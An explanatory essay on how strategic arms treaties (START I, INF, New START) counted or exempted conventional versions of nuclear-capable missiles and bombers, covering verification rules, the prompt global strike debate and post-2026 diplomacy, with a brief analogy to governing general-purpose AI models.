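# Conventional and nuclear versions of the same delivery system in strategic arms treaties, and what they suggest for general-purpose AI

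## What a strategic arms treaty counts, and why conventional versions are a problem

Strategic arms treaties limited the long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could use to strike each other with nuclear warheads. The two with the most detailed rules are START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010. Some of the missiles and bombers under these treaties can also carry conventional (non-nuclear) weapons, so the negotiators had to decide whether a missile or bomber with conventional weapons should count toward a country's limit. They decided differently for different weapons, and their reasons are relevant to any technology whose harmless and dangerous versions look alike.

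### The weapons

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. The missile or aircraft that carries it to the target is the delivery system.

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes, then coasts along a high arc, mostly through space, and falls on its target. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) launch from underground silos or vehicles on land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) launch from tubes in submarines. Each warhead sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere, and one missile can carry several re-entry vehicles.

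A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, with wings and an engine that runs for the whole flight. Ships and submarines fire sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs), and aircraft release air-launched ones (ALCMs). A heavy bomber is one that a treaty treats as strategic because of its range or because it carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The *New START Treaty* lists the American B-52, B-1 and B-2 and the Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 as heavy bombers.

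### Why the treaties count launchers and bombers

Negotiators based their limits on missile silos, submarines and bombers because satellites can count them. Silos are large, fixed concrete structures, submarines have to come into port, and bombers stand on airfields. A nuclear warhead in its re-entry vehicle is about the size of a person, and a government can keep it in a bunker or move it in a closed truck.

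The rules in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, the text of START I with its later amendments, closely follow what an outsider can see. A new silo counted once builders had dug it and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. A submarine's launch tubes counted when the submarine first went into the water, and a bomber counted when its airframe first left the assembly building. Taking a missile out of its silo did not lower the count, because the treaty treated every deployed launcher as if it held a missile.

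A counting rule then converted the number of launchers into a number of warheads. For each existing type of missile, the two governments recorded an agreed number of warheads in a shared database. For a new type, the number was normally the most re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested on it. Warheads counted this way are called attributed warheads, and the number a treaty attributes to a missile or bomber may differ from the number aboard. For missiles, any difference was usually an overcount. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that counting launchers gave an upper limit on the warheads a country could deploy, though not necessarily the actual number.

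The rule could also undercount the warheads on bombers. START I counted ten warheads for each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, though it allowed each to carry up to 20. It counted eight for each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers, which could carry 16. A bomber with only nuclear bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

New START replaced attribution with a real count where inspectors could make one. For deployed ICBMs and SLBMs, it counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile. For bombers, it kept an arbitrary figure of one warhead each, although the Arms Control Association gives their maximum load as 16 to 20. Inspectors would have found no warheads to count on bombers, because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard them.

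| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | July 1991 | April 2010 |
| In force | 1994 to 2009 | 2011 to 2026 |
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | no single limit | 800 |
| Warheads | 6,000 attributed | 1,550, counting one for each deployed bomber |

"Deployed" means roughly that the weapon is in place and ready for use, as when a missile is in its launcher or a bomber is at its base and not in long repair. New START's limit of 800 also covered empty launchers and bombers under repair, to prevent breakout, in which a country rapidly exceeds the limits using systems it has kept outside the count. Neither treaty tracked warheads after their owner removed them from a deployed launcher, so both countries legally kept large stocks in storage.

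### How each side checked the other

Each government gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and locations, and sent notifications whenever something changed. Under New START, Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled ICBM or SLBM left the factory at Votkinsk, and again when it reached its destination, so American analysts knew when and where to look.

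Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties called national technical means. Both treaties forbade interference with these sensors and concealment that would defeat them, with exceptions for ordinary cover at missile bases. Each missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, so that one could not be passed off as another.

Inspections covered what sensors could not determine. New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them. The other eight were for places such as storage and repair sites. Inspectors also used these eight to confirm that a side had converted or destroyed what it said it had.

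### Why conventional versions are a problem

This machinery works well for counting launchers and bombers, but much less well for finding out what they are for. The United States built nuclear and conventional versions of the Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired from ships and submarines, with nearly the same body, and a satellite photograph would not have distinguished them. While New START was in force, the US Air Force removed the nuclear equipment from part of its B-52 fleet, but the converted bombers still looked much like the others. Checking what is aboard on a given day doesn't help either. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their nuclear weapons in storage. Nuclear and conventional B-52s therefore both normally fly without nuclear weapons, and they differ in whether they have the equipment that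 would let the crew carry and release one.

If conventional versions count, a country that put single conventional warheads on 20 of its ICBMs would have only 680 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,530 warheads left for its nuclear force under New START. Weapons that the treaty was not meant to limit would reduce its nuclear allowance.

If the treaty instead does not count conventional versions, twenty uncounted bombers that could quietly be made to carry nuclear weapons again would add as many as 400 warheads, using the upper end of the Arms Control Association's range. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers. An exempt version can be secretly nuclear, or it can be conventional until its owner decides to arm it with nuclear weapons.

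The United States and its negotiating partner settled on three answers:

- They counted every ICBM and SLBM, whatever it carried, so that a conventional warhead used up the limits just as a nuclear one did.
- They left out of the central limits any heavy bomber equipped only for conventional weapons, provided that the other side could tell it from a nuclear one.
- They kept SLCMs out of START I's limits and exchanged political declarations about the nuclear ones, which are statements that bind a government politically but not under international law.

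These cases differ in distinguishability, which is how easily another party can tell the variants apart by observation or inspection, and in conversion, which is how much work it takes to turn a conventional system into a nuclear one. To justify an exemption, a conventional version must be both easy to recognise and hard to convert. Conventional bombers that inspectors can recognise but mechanics can refit in a weekend are still a reserve of nuclear bombers. Even if refitting takes a year, a party could hide converted bombers among the exempt ones if nobody can tell them apart.

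A general-purpose AI model, trained for many kinds of task, raises the same problem, because one model may find and repair software faults and also find faults for an attacker to exploit. A treaty on such models would also have to count all of them, exempt those their developers have restricted to benign uses, or rely on declarations. The choice would again depend on whether outsiders can tell restricted models from unrestricted ones and how easily one can be turned into the other.

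### After New START

No strategic arms treaty is now in force to settle these questions. New START was to last ten years, with one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in February 2021. Two years later Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits, and it seems to have mostly done so. The Federation of American Scientists quotes State Department reports of no large-scale activity above the limits. In one of them, however, the department judged from national technical means alone that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

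In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep observing the central limits, without verification, for one year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good, but the United States gave no formal reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to Averre (2026), in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, Trump had promised days before the expiry, "We'll just do a better agreement."

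On the day New START expired, Axios reported that negotiators had discussed staying within its limits for a while longer. On the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) described this as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff had reportedly worked out with the Russians in Abu Dhabi. Neither president had agreed to it when the report appeared. If the deal ever took effect, it ended in early August. By December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) described Putin's offer as one Trump had turned down, and it reported no negotiations with either Russia or China.

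Lewis and Stein's more basic objection was that any such arrangement keeps the treaty's numbers but drops its definitions. The limits of 700, 800 and 1,550 don't determine whether a conventional warhead on an ICBM counts, or a B-52 without its nuclear equipment. Those rules were in the counting articles and the protocol, which lapsed with the rest of the treaty. Two governments could therefore both promise to respect the central limits and mean different forces. Lewis's example was the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that he thinks Putin treats as an ICBM or a shorter-range missile, whichever is convenient.

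The subject came up again on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen. Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, though officials had expected no major deal (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). The summit produced a statement of four short points (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The last point repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement contains no limits or dates and does not mention New START. The Arms Control Association called it useful but woefully insufficient, noting that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022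 and have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. A day after the summit, Abdalla (2026) reported in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* that Trump was casting doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal at all.

Moscow was no more encouraging. In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov spoke of signals from Washington about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, but he wanted American policy towards Russia to change first (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков*, 2026). On 20 November he said the three-way summit might bring detailed work on the subject closer, but he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, whether with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026).

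The three governments also disagree about who and what a new treaty should cover. Washington wants China in it. In February Beijing declined to join disarmament negotiations for now, saying its arsenal is nowhere near the size of the other two. Ryabkov said in November that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms are appearing. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a report for the US Congress, records a more specific warning from the Russian ambassador that if a new treaty covered the Russian systems that worried Washington, Moscow would insist on dealing with American missile defences and strategic conventional weapons too.

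## Counting every ballistic missile, whatever it carries

START I and New START needed no special clause to count conventional ICBMs and SLBMs like nuclear ones, because their definitions of a missile already cover both.

In the U.S. Department of State text of START I, Article III(9)(b) provides that once a country has flight-tested or deployed a ballistic missile "for weapon delivery", every missile of that type counts as a weapon-delivery vehicle, including those that have never carried a weapon. Article III(9)(c) extends the rule to cruise missiles. The US government's commentary on the treaty, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, defines a weapon as any mechanism or device designed to damage or destroy the target at which its owner directs it. Conventional and nuclear warheads both meet that definition. The *Analysis* explicitly concludes that an ICBM with a non-nuclear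 warhead would still be an ICBM.

START I counted each re-entry vehicle on a missile as one warhead, whatever was inside it. "Warhead" in the treaty was a counting unit, not a physical object, so a conventional re-entry vehicle could use up a limit that most people thought of as nuclear.

A single weapon-delivery test brought a whole type of missile into the treaty, and later peaceful flights, however many, did not remove it. Under New START, a type left only when its owner had eliminated or converted every launcher for it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, New START was more lenient than START I in allowing a side to convert individual launchers so that they no longer counted. A converted launcher had to be unable to fire any ballistic missile, so changing the missile's warhead was not enough. The US Navy, for example, disabled four tubes on each of its Trident submarines.

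### Why count the missile and not the warhead

A government can count the other side's silos and submarine launch tubes by satellite, but it cannot see what warhead a missile carries. If a treaty counts every missile, the government doesn't need to know which ones are nuclear.

The rule also removes any reason to mislabel a missile as conventional. Suppose New START had exempted conventional ICBMs and the United States had declared 100 of its 400 Minuteman IIIs conventional. The silos would have looked the same in Russian satellite images. Each Minuteman III has room for three re-entry vehicles, so those 100 missiles could later have taken up to 300 nuclear warheads, nearly a fifth of the treaty's limit of 1,550. Meanwhile, the United States could have added 100 other nuclear missiles and bombers under the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

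Under the actual rule, the country would have gained nothing from the declaration, because all 400 missiles counted anyway. A country could still add warheads to a single-warhead conventional missile, but it could do the same with a single-warhead nuclear one, so labeling a missile conventional gave it no extra capacity to add warheads.

The negotiators did have a way to check whether an object on a missile was nuclear. New START left decoys and inert ballast carried beside nuclear re-entry vehicles out of the warhead count, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that these objects were not nuclear. The Obama administration's commentary for the Senate, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, traces this exemption to a shared assumption that mixing nuclear and conventional re-entry vehicles on one missile had no military advantage. If a missile carried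 only conventional re-entry vehicles, each one counted as a warhead.

The two governments were willing to use detectors to check ballast but not to exempt conventional missiles. A likely reason is that a detector shows only what is on the missile on the day of the inspection. If the owner later swaps ballast for a warhead, the missile still counts toward the limits and the next inspection may expose the extra warhead, whereas rearming an exempt missile adds a whole nuclear missile to the owner's force.

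### The INF Treaty

The rule is older than START I. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under Article VII(1), which has nearly the same wording as START I's rule, if a side had flight-tested or deployed a missile for weapon delivery, all missiles of that type were considered weapon-delivery vehicles (Reagan Library, 1987). The definitions cover range, flight path and launch from the ground, but not the warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* confirms that the ban applied to missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, but not to missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

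The treaty did use warhead numbers for its interim limits, which applied while the two sides were destroying their missiles. But it took the number for each type of missile from an agreed list, so inspectors did not have to count the warheads on individual missiles. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years.

Counting missiles regardless of warhead spares inspectors from determining which warhead each one carries, but they still have to tell similar missiles apart. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, recount that the first stage of the SS-20, the Soviet missile that had prompted the negotiations, was effectively identical to that of the SS-25, an ICBM that the treaty allowed. The same factory, at Votkinsk, made both. The Soviet side disclosed this only in the final weeks, and the talks would have failed if the negotiators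 had not found a way to handle it. Their solution included stationing American monitors at the factory gates.

The ban also had a military drawback, which critics raised at the time. In November 1987, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces’ Balance* objected that the treaty would give up conventional ground-launched cruise missiles along with nuclear ones, although NATO's defence depended on them more than the Soviet Union's did. It also predicted that the Soviet Union would stockpile such missiles as supposedly sea-launched ones, which could easily be fired from land. The worry was technically reasonable, since the American cruise missile that the treaty banned was itself a Tomahawk on a mobile ground launcher.

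Moscow wanted the treaty also to cover American aircraft in Europe that could carry nuclear weapons. Washington refused because, as Bohlen and colleagues explain, these aircraft had mainly conventional roles, and limits on them could have restricted the movement of aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean. It could give up conventional ground-launched missiles more easily because it was not relying on them. A government will agree to a rule that ignores the warhead when the conventional version matters little to it, which is also why the rule was acceptable in New START.

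### The bargain in New START

By 2009 the United States was considering putting conventional warheads on long-range missiles so that it could hit a target anywhere in the world within about an hour without using a nuclear weapon. It called this capability conventional prompt global strike. Russia asked for New START to ban conventional warheads on strategic ballistic missiles.

The Congressional Research Service lists several reasons that Russian officials gave. Russia might not know whether an approaching missile was nuclear, or whether it was heading for Russia. The United States could use accurate conventional missiles to destroy important Russian targets with little warning and without the political burden of using nuclear weapons. It might also later replace the conventional warheads with nuclear ones and exceed the limits.

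The United States rejected a ban, saying that it wanted the weapons for prompt strikes elsewhere and did not envision using them against Russia. Russia got the counting rule and a sentence in the preamble saying that the two governments are "mindful of the impact of conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs on strategic stability". The preamble sentence imposes no obligation, but the counting rule did. The rule fully addressed Russia's last concern, that conventional warheads could be swapped for nuclear ones, because a swap would leave the total unchanged. It only partly addressed the fear of conventional attack, by making each conventionally armed missile take up a place under the limit that a nuclear one could have filled. It did not help radar operators tell whether an incoming missile was conventional or nuclear.

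The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in its October 2010 report recommending the treaty, noted that conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs would count toward all three of the treaty's central limits. The administration still told Congress that the treaty did not constrain its plans. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2010), a State Department fact sheet issued on the day of signature, opens with this assurance and then explains that conventional missiles and warheads would count. Both statements could be true only if the United States wanted very few of these weapons, as the administration argued it did.

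### What counting would cost

The best test of that argument is a plan from a few years earlier. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on two of the Trident II missiles on each of 12 Navy submarines, with four warheads per missile. The other missiles on those submarines would have stayed nuclear. The conventional warheads would have relied on the force of their impact or scattered metal rods over the target.

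START I was still in force then. It counted every Trident tube and attributed eight warheads to each missile, so changing the warheads would not have changed the American total. Under New START, which counted the re-entry vehicles actually aboard, the plan's 24 missiles and 96 warheads would have used 3.4 per cent of the limit of 700 and 6.2 per cent of the limit of 1,550, respectively.

The effect on the nuclear force would have been small. The United States planned under New START for 240 deployed Trident missiles with 1,090 warheads, or about 4.5 each. With 24 of those missiles conventional, the other 216 would have carried 994 nuclear warheads, or about 4.6 each. The United States would have had 1,454 nuclear warheads under the treaty's count instead of 1,550, and needed no new missiles or submarines.

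Advocates of prompt conventional strike objected more broadly that a treaty meant to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons should not penalize a country for replacing some of them with conventional ones. Bombers and ships may need many hours or days to come within range of a target, and some targets are exposed only briefly, such as a terrorist leader at a known address or a missile that a hostile state is fuelling. If only nuclear missiles can arrive in time, a president has to choose between a nuclear strike and no strike. The treaty also did not bind China, which could build as many conventional missiles as it liked.

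The administration agreed that the weapons would be useful, and its fact sheet described them as a possible source of "more credible and technically suitable options" for new threats. But it wanted only a small number. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2010 that the administration had already concluded that conventional ICBMs and SLBMs should be limited to a "niche capability", so that the country could count them under the treaty and still keep a robust nuclear force (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ballistic, Yes, Non-Ballistic, No*).

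That reply is sound for a force the size of the 2006 plan but weakens quickly as the force grows. The table assumes four warheads on each missile, as in that plan.

| Conventional missiles | Share of 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Share of 1,550 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| 200 | 28.6% | 51.6% |

A force of 100 conventional missiles would have used a quarter of the warhead limit, and a new treaty with lower limits would raise every figure in the table. Advocates who wanted only a handful of missiles for fleeting targets had little reason to object to the rule. Those who wanted enough conventional missiles to strike hundreds of targets in one country would have had to choose between that force and part of the nuclear one. Russia also had the most interest in the rule in that case, because a large conventional force would have been the most threatening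 to its own missiles and the most useful as a hidden nuclear reserve.

Neither country put a conventional ICBM or SLBM into service while New START was in force. The rule may have discouraged them a little, but the American project had run into trouble for other reasons before the treaty existed.

### A missile on a radar screen

The Bush administration asked for $127 million for the Trident plan in the 2007 budget and about $175 million in the 2008 budget. Congress refused most of the first request, and instead of granting the second it put $100 million into a general fund for research on prompt conventional strike. Members were mainly worried that Russia would mistake a Trident launched from a nuclear-armed submarine for the start of a nuclear attack. President Vladimir Putin had warned in a May 2006 speech that such a launch could provoke a full-scale nuclear counterattack.

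The worry arises because early-warning sensors cannot show what is inside a re-entry vehicle. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor during the few minutes it burns. Ground radars later pick up the re-entry vehicles as they come over the horizon, and computers project their path to a rough point of impact. An ICBM flies for about half an hour, so by the time radar has confirmed the track, leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles before warheads land on them.

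In *Silver Bullet?* (2013), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the problem troubling Congress, which he called warhead ambiguity, had drawn attention away from others that might be as serious. With destination ambiguity, a state cannot tell whether a weapon is heading for its own territory or a neighbour's. With target ambiguity, it knows that the weapon is coming but not whether the attacker is aiming at its nuclear forces or at conventional forces nearby. A state that correctly identified every warhead as conventional could therefore still believe that its nuclear forces were under attack.

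Supporters of the Trident plan answered that a few missiles do not look like a disarming attack, because Russia had hundreds of launchers and nobody trying to destroy them would start with two missiles from one submarine. In a 2008 study, the US National Research Council accepted that no measure could remove the ambiguity entirely, but judged the risk of a nuclear response to a small conventional strike to be very low. This argument is persuasive in peacetime but weaker in a war between nuclear powers, when a single warhead could be meant to blind radars or kill leaders ahead of a larger attack.

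Several measures might reduce the risk further:

- Notification. The attacker could tell Russia about a launch shortly before or after it happened. Washington and Moscow already had round-the-clock centres for exchanging such messages, and since 1988 they had notified each other of ICBM and SLBM test launches. The difficulty is that a government planning a nuclear attack could send the same message.
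- Separate basing. Conventional ICBMs could stand at coastal sites far from the nuclear silos of the American interior, and Russia could inspect those sites in advance. Infrared satellites can locate a launch point well enough to tell a coastal base from a nuclear missile field. This would not work for the Trident plan, which put both kinds of missile on the same submarine.
- A different flight path. A weapon that flew lower than an ICBM, or that glided for most of its journey, would not look like a nuclear ballistic missile. But a glider can turn, so its destination is harder to predict, and ground radars detect it later because it stays lower. Acton's distinction is useful here, because a change that reduces warhead ambiguity may increase destination ambiguity.

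Two launches show how notification has worked in practice. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists fired a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who reported a possible SLBM, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea. In November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro without a nuclear payload. Russia notified the United States about half an hour beforehand, and no nuclear alert followed. This success offers limited reassurance, because the missile was never heading for the United States.

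Counting does not solve any of these problems. Even if a treaty counts every conventional ICBM correctly, a radar operator still cannot tell what one is carrying. Warhead ambiguity is a reason to ban such missiles, as Russia proposed, or to separate them from nuclear ones. It supports the counting rule only indirectly, because a country will probably build fewer conventional missiles if each one counts against its nuclear allowance.

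### Weapons that glide

The American projects that survived Congress's objections were boost-glide weapons. A rocket accelerates a glider to high speed and releases it, and the glider then uses aerodynamic lift to cover most of the distance through the upper atmosphere. The State Department's 2010 fact sheet lists three such projects, run by the Air Force, the Army and the Pentagon's research agency. New START defined a ballistic missile as one with a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path, and a long-range glider does not follow such a trajectory. The counting rule therefore did not apply to the conventional weapons the United States was developing in 2010. It did apply to conventional ballistic missiles, but those were only proposals.

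The treaty had a procedure for weapons that its definitions did not cover. Under Article V, a party that believed a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm was emerging could raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. The United States told Russia during the talks that it would not regard a future non-nuclear system as a new kind of strategic arm unless the system met one of the treaty's existing definitions. If Russia challenged such a weapon, the United States would have to try to resolve the matter in the commission but could deploy the weapon in the meantime.

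This repeated an argument from the START I negotiations. Both sides accepted that the treaty would cover new kinds of nuclear arms comparable to the existing ones. The United States held that it would not cover new non-nuclear kinds, and the Soviet Union disagreed. The negotiators left the dispute to a commission with no power to delay deployment.

In 2010 and 2011 each legislature endorsed its own side's reading. The US Senate approved New START with a formal understanding that future long-range non-nuclear systems outside the treaty's definitions would not be new kinds of strategic arms, and that the treaty did not restrict testing or deploying them. Russia's ratification law held that the commission should settle whether the treaty applied to any new kind of strategic arm before it was deployed. These positions conflicted, but the disagreement had no immediate consequences because neither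 country had a conventional weapon of this kind ready to deploy.

Russia deployed a nuclear glider, the Avangard, and accepted that it counted toward the treaty's limits because it rides on an ICBM of a type the treaty already covered. Russia exhibited the Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019. On the American reading, a conventional glider on a newly designed rocket would not have counted.

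The treaties counted ballistic missiles the same way whatever their warheads contained, so inspectors did not have to find out what ICBMs and SLBMs carried. Under the American reading, however, a glider on a new rocket could be a new kind of strategic arm only if it was nuclear. Inspectors would therefore have had to find out what each glider carried, and New START contained no procedure for doing this.

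### Who is building long-range conventional missiles now

These projects produced an American glider with a shorter range than its sponsors first imagined. The Army's version, Dark Eagle, has a published range of about 2,800 kilometres, and the Navy is fitting the same glider to ships. The INF Treaty would have barred the Army from deploying it on land, but the treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile.

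China has come closest to a conventional missile of intercontinental range. In its annual report on China's armed forces, published in December 2024, the Pentagon estimated the range of the DF-27 ballistic missile at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres and judged that China might be exploring conventional missiles able to reach the continental United States. The strategic arms treaties define an ICBM as a land-based ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, so the estimate for the DF-27 includes ranges below and above the threshold. American intelligence documents leaked in 2023 also describe a test of the DF-27 with a glider. If China joined a treaty with New START's definitions, the parties would have to agree on the missile's range and flight path to decide whether it counted.

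Russia's Oreshnik presents a similar difficulty, because a treaty that counted only missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres might leave it out even though it can carry nuclear warheads. Russia describes it as an intermediate-range missile, and the Pentagon has said that its design derives from the RS-26, which Russia had tested as an ICBM. Russia has used the Oreshnik in Ukraine without nuclear warheads, and Belarus announced in December 2025 that the missile had entered service there.

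South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has built the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead of about eight tonnes for destroying deep bunkers. With that load it is a regional weapon, but analysts estimate that it could fly several thousand kilometres with a one-tonne warhead. Russian and Chinese radar operators would have to take it into account, but a treaty modelled on New START would not cover it, because New START bound only the United States and Russia.

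## Exempting conventional bombers that can be told apart

The two governments gave up little by counting conventional ICBMs and SLBMs, because neither had any in service. But both used their bombers for conventional war. American B-52s bombed Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, and in June 2025 seven B-2s attacked Iranian nuclear sites with conventional bunker-busting bombs. Russia has fired conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine from its Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers since 2022.

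A treaty that counted every heavy bomber would still have allowed these missions, since a government may load a counted bomber with conventional bombs whenever it likes. But bombers kept only for conventional war would have counted toward the limits, so a government near its limit would have had a reason to scrap useful aircraft. American officials could describe conventional ICBMs as a niche capability, but conventional bombers were clearly more than that.

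Bombers are also easier to inspect than missiles. A B-52 is about 49 metres long and stands in the open at a known air base. Inspectors can walk round it, look into the weapons bay and examine the weapon attachment points under the wings. A bomber's nuclear equipment stays on the aircraft between missions, whereas technicians can swap a missile's warhead. Finding no nuclear equipment on a bomber is therefore some evidence that it will still have none in the following weeks, though how strong that evidence is depends on how hard the equipment is to put back.

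A mistake about a bomber is also less dangerous than one about a missile, because a bomber takes hours to reach its target and its commanders can recall it on the way.

The argument against exempting conventional bombers is that they have the same airframe, engines and range as the nuclear bombers that are counted. START I allowed the exemption anyway, under conditions that take up a good part of the treaty.

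### The bomber categories in START I

They began by putting figures on the definition of a heavy bomber. Under the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, the treaty's annex of definitions, a bomber was heavy if any aircraft of its type could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling, or carried nuclear ALCMs with a range above 600 kilometres, which the treaty called long-range. A big bomber that its owner had not declared heavy still counted as heavy if its outline, seen from above, covered more than 310 square metres. The owner could escape this only by satisfying the other side that the aircraft met neither test. (The Soviet Backfire bomber stayed out under a separate political declaration.)

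The annex then sorted heavy bombers into five categories. A sixth group, "former heavy bombers", consisted of reconnaissance, tanker and jamming aircraft that shared a bomber's airframe but carried no weapons for attacking the ground.

| START I category | Counted toward the 1,600 limit? | Attributed warheads | Separate cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs | Yes | 10 for each of the first 150 American bombers, 8 for each of the first 180 Soviet ones, actual capacity beyond that | None |
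| Equipped for other nuclear weapons | Yes | 1 | None |
| Conventional | No | 0 | 75, shared |
| Training | No | 0 | 75, shared |
| Former heavy bombers | No | 0 | 75, shared |
| Test | No | 0 | 20 |

The definition of a "deployed heavy bomber" covered every heavy bomber except test, training and conventional ones. The central limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads applied only to deployed systems, so conventional bombers did not count toward either.

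The figure for American bombers was higher than for Soviet ones because American bombers could carry more cruise missiles. Above the thresholds, each additional bomber counted as the number of warheads it could carry. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a B-52G beyond the first 150 would have counted as 12 warheads and a B-52H as 20. A fleet of 160 B-52Hs equipped for these missiles would have counted as 1,700 warheads (150 at 10 and 10 at 20), though it could have carried 3,200. The stricter count above the thresholds was a concession to Soviet complaints that ten was too low. The discounts left up to 1,500 American warheads and 1,440 Soviet ones uncounted.

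These numbers determined which kind of cheating would gain the most. Passing off an American cruise-missile bomber as one that carried only bombs would have lowered the warhead count by nine. Passing it off as conventional would have lowered the count by one more and freed a place under the limit of 1,600. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that neither country had any conventional heavy bombers when the two presidents signed the treaty. The conventional category was for the future, and the sharpest arguments in 1991 were about cruise missiles.

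### Treating the unrecognisable bomber as nuclear

Article III(9)(e) of the treaty text published by the U.S. Department of State treated every bomber of a type as equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs if any bomber of that type was. The only exceptions were bombers that lacked the equipment and could be distinguished from those that had it. Most of these exceptions still counted as one warhead each, because another paragraph treated any heavy bomber without long-range nuclear ALCMs as equipped for other nuclear weapons unless it belonged to the conventional, test or training category.

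If the United States had equipped 100 B-52s for nuclear cruise missiles and removed the nuclear equipment from another 40 without leaving any difference that an inspector could see, all 140 would have counted as cruise-missile carriers. The 40 conventional aircraft would have counted as 400 warheads instead of none, and the Soviet Union would not have had to prove that any of them was secretly nuclear. Because doubt about a bomber counted against its owner, the owner had good reason to make the difference obvious.

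"Distinguishable" had an exact meaning. Two aircraft had to differ by the "totality of functional and external differences" that the other side could observe with national technical means or, if it thought those observations inconclusive, during an inspection. The commentary published by FAS explains how this worked in practice:

- There always had to be a functional difference, meaning one that affected what the aircraft could do. A painted stripe alone was not enough.
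- If the functional difference was inside the aircraft, the owner had to add an external one.
- The owner chose the distinguishing features and showed them to the other side at an exhibition. They had to be meaningful, and a government that found them inadequate could complain to the treaty's commission.
- The owner did not have to make the features visible to satellites, or park the aircraft where satellites would see them. They did have to be visible to inspectors.

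The last point makes the exemption depend on inspections. If the feature that distinguishes a conventional bomber is too small to see by satellite, a government without inspectors on the ground has only the owner's word that the bomber is conventional.

The treaty also had different rules for conversion in each direction. A bomber newly equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs counted in its new category as soon as it left the workshop, and the treaty prescribed no procedure for the work. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that "there is no cheating scenario in such a conversion", since nobody gains by falsely claiming to have more nuclear weapons. A bomber converted to a less heavily counted category changed status only after the other side had inspected it or a 20-day inspection period had expired.

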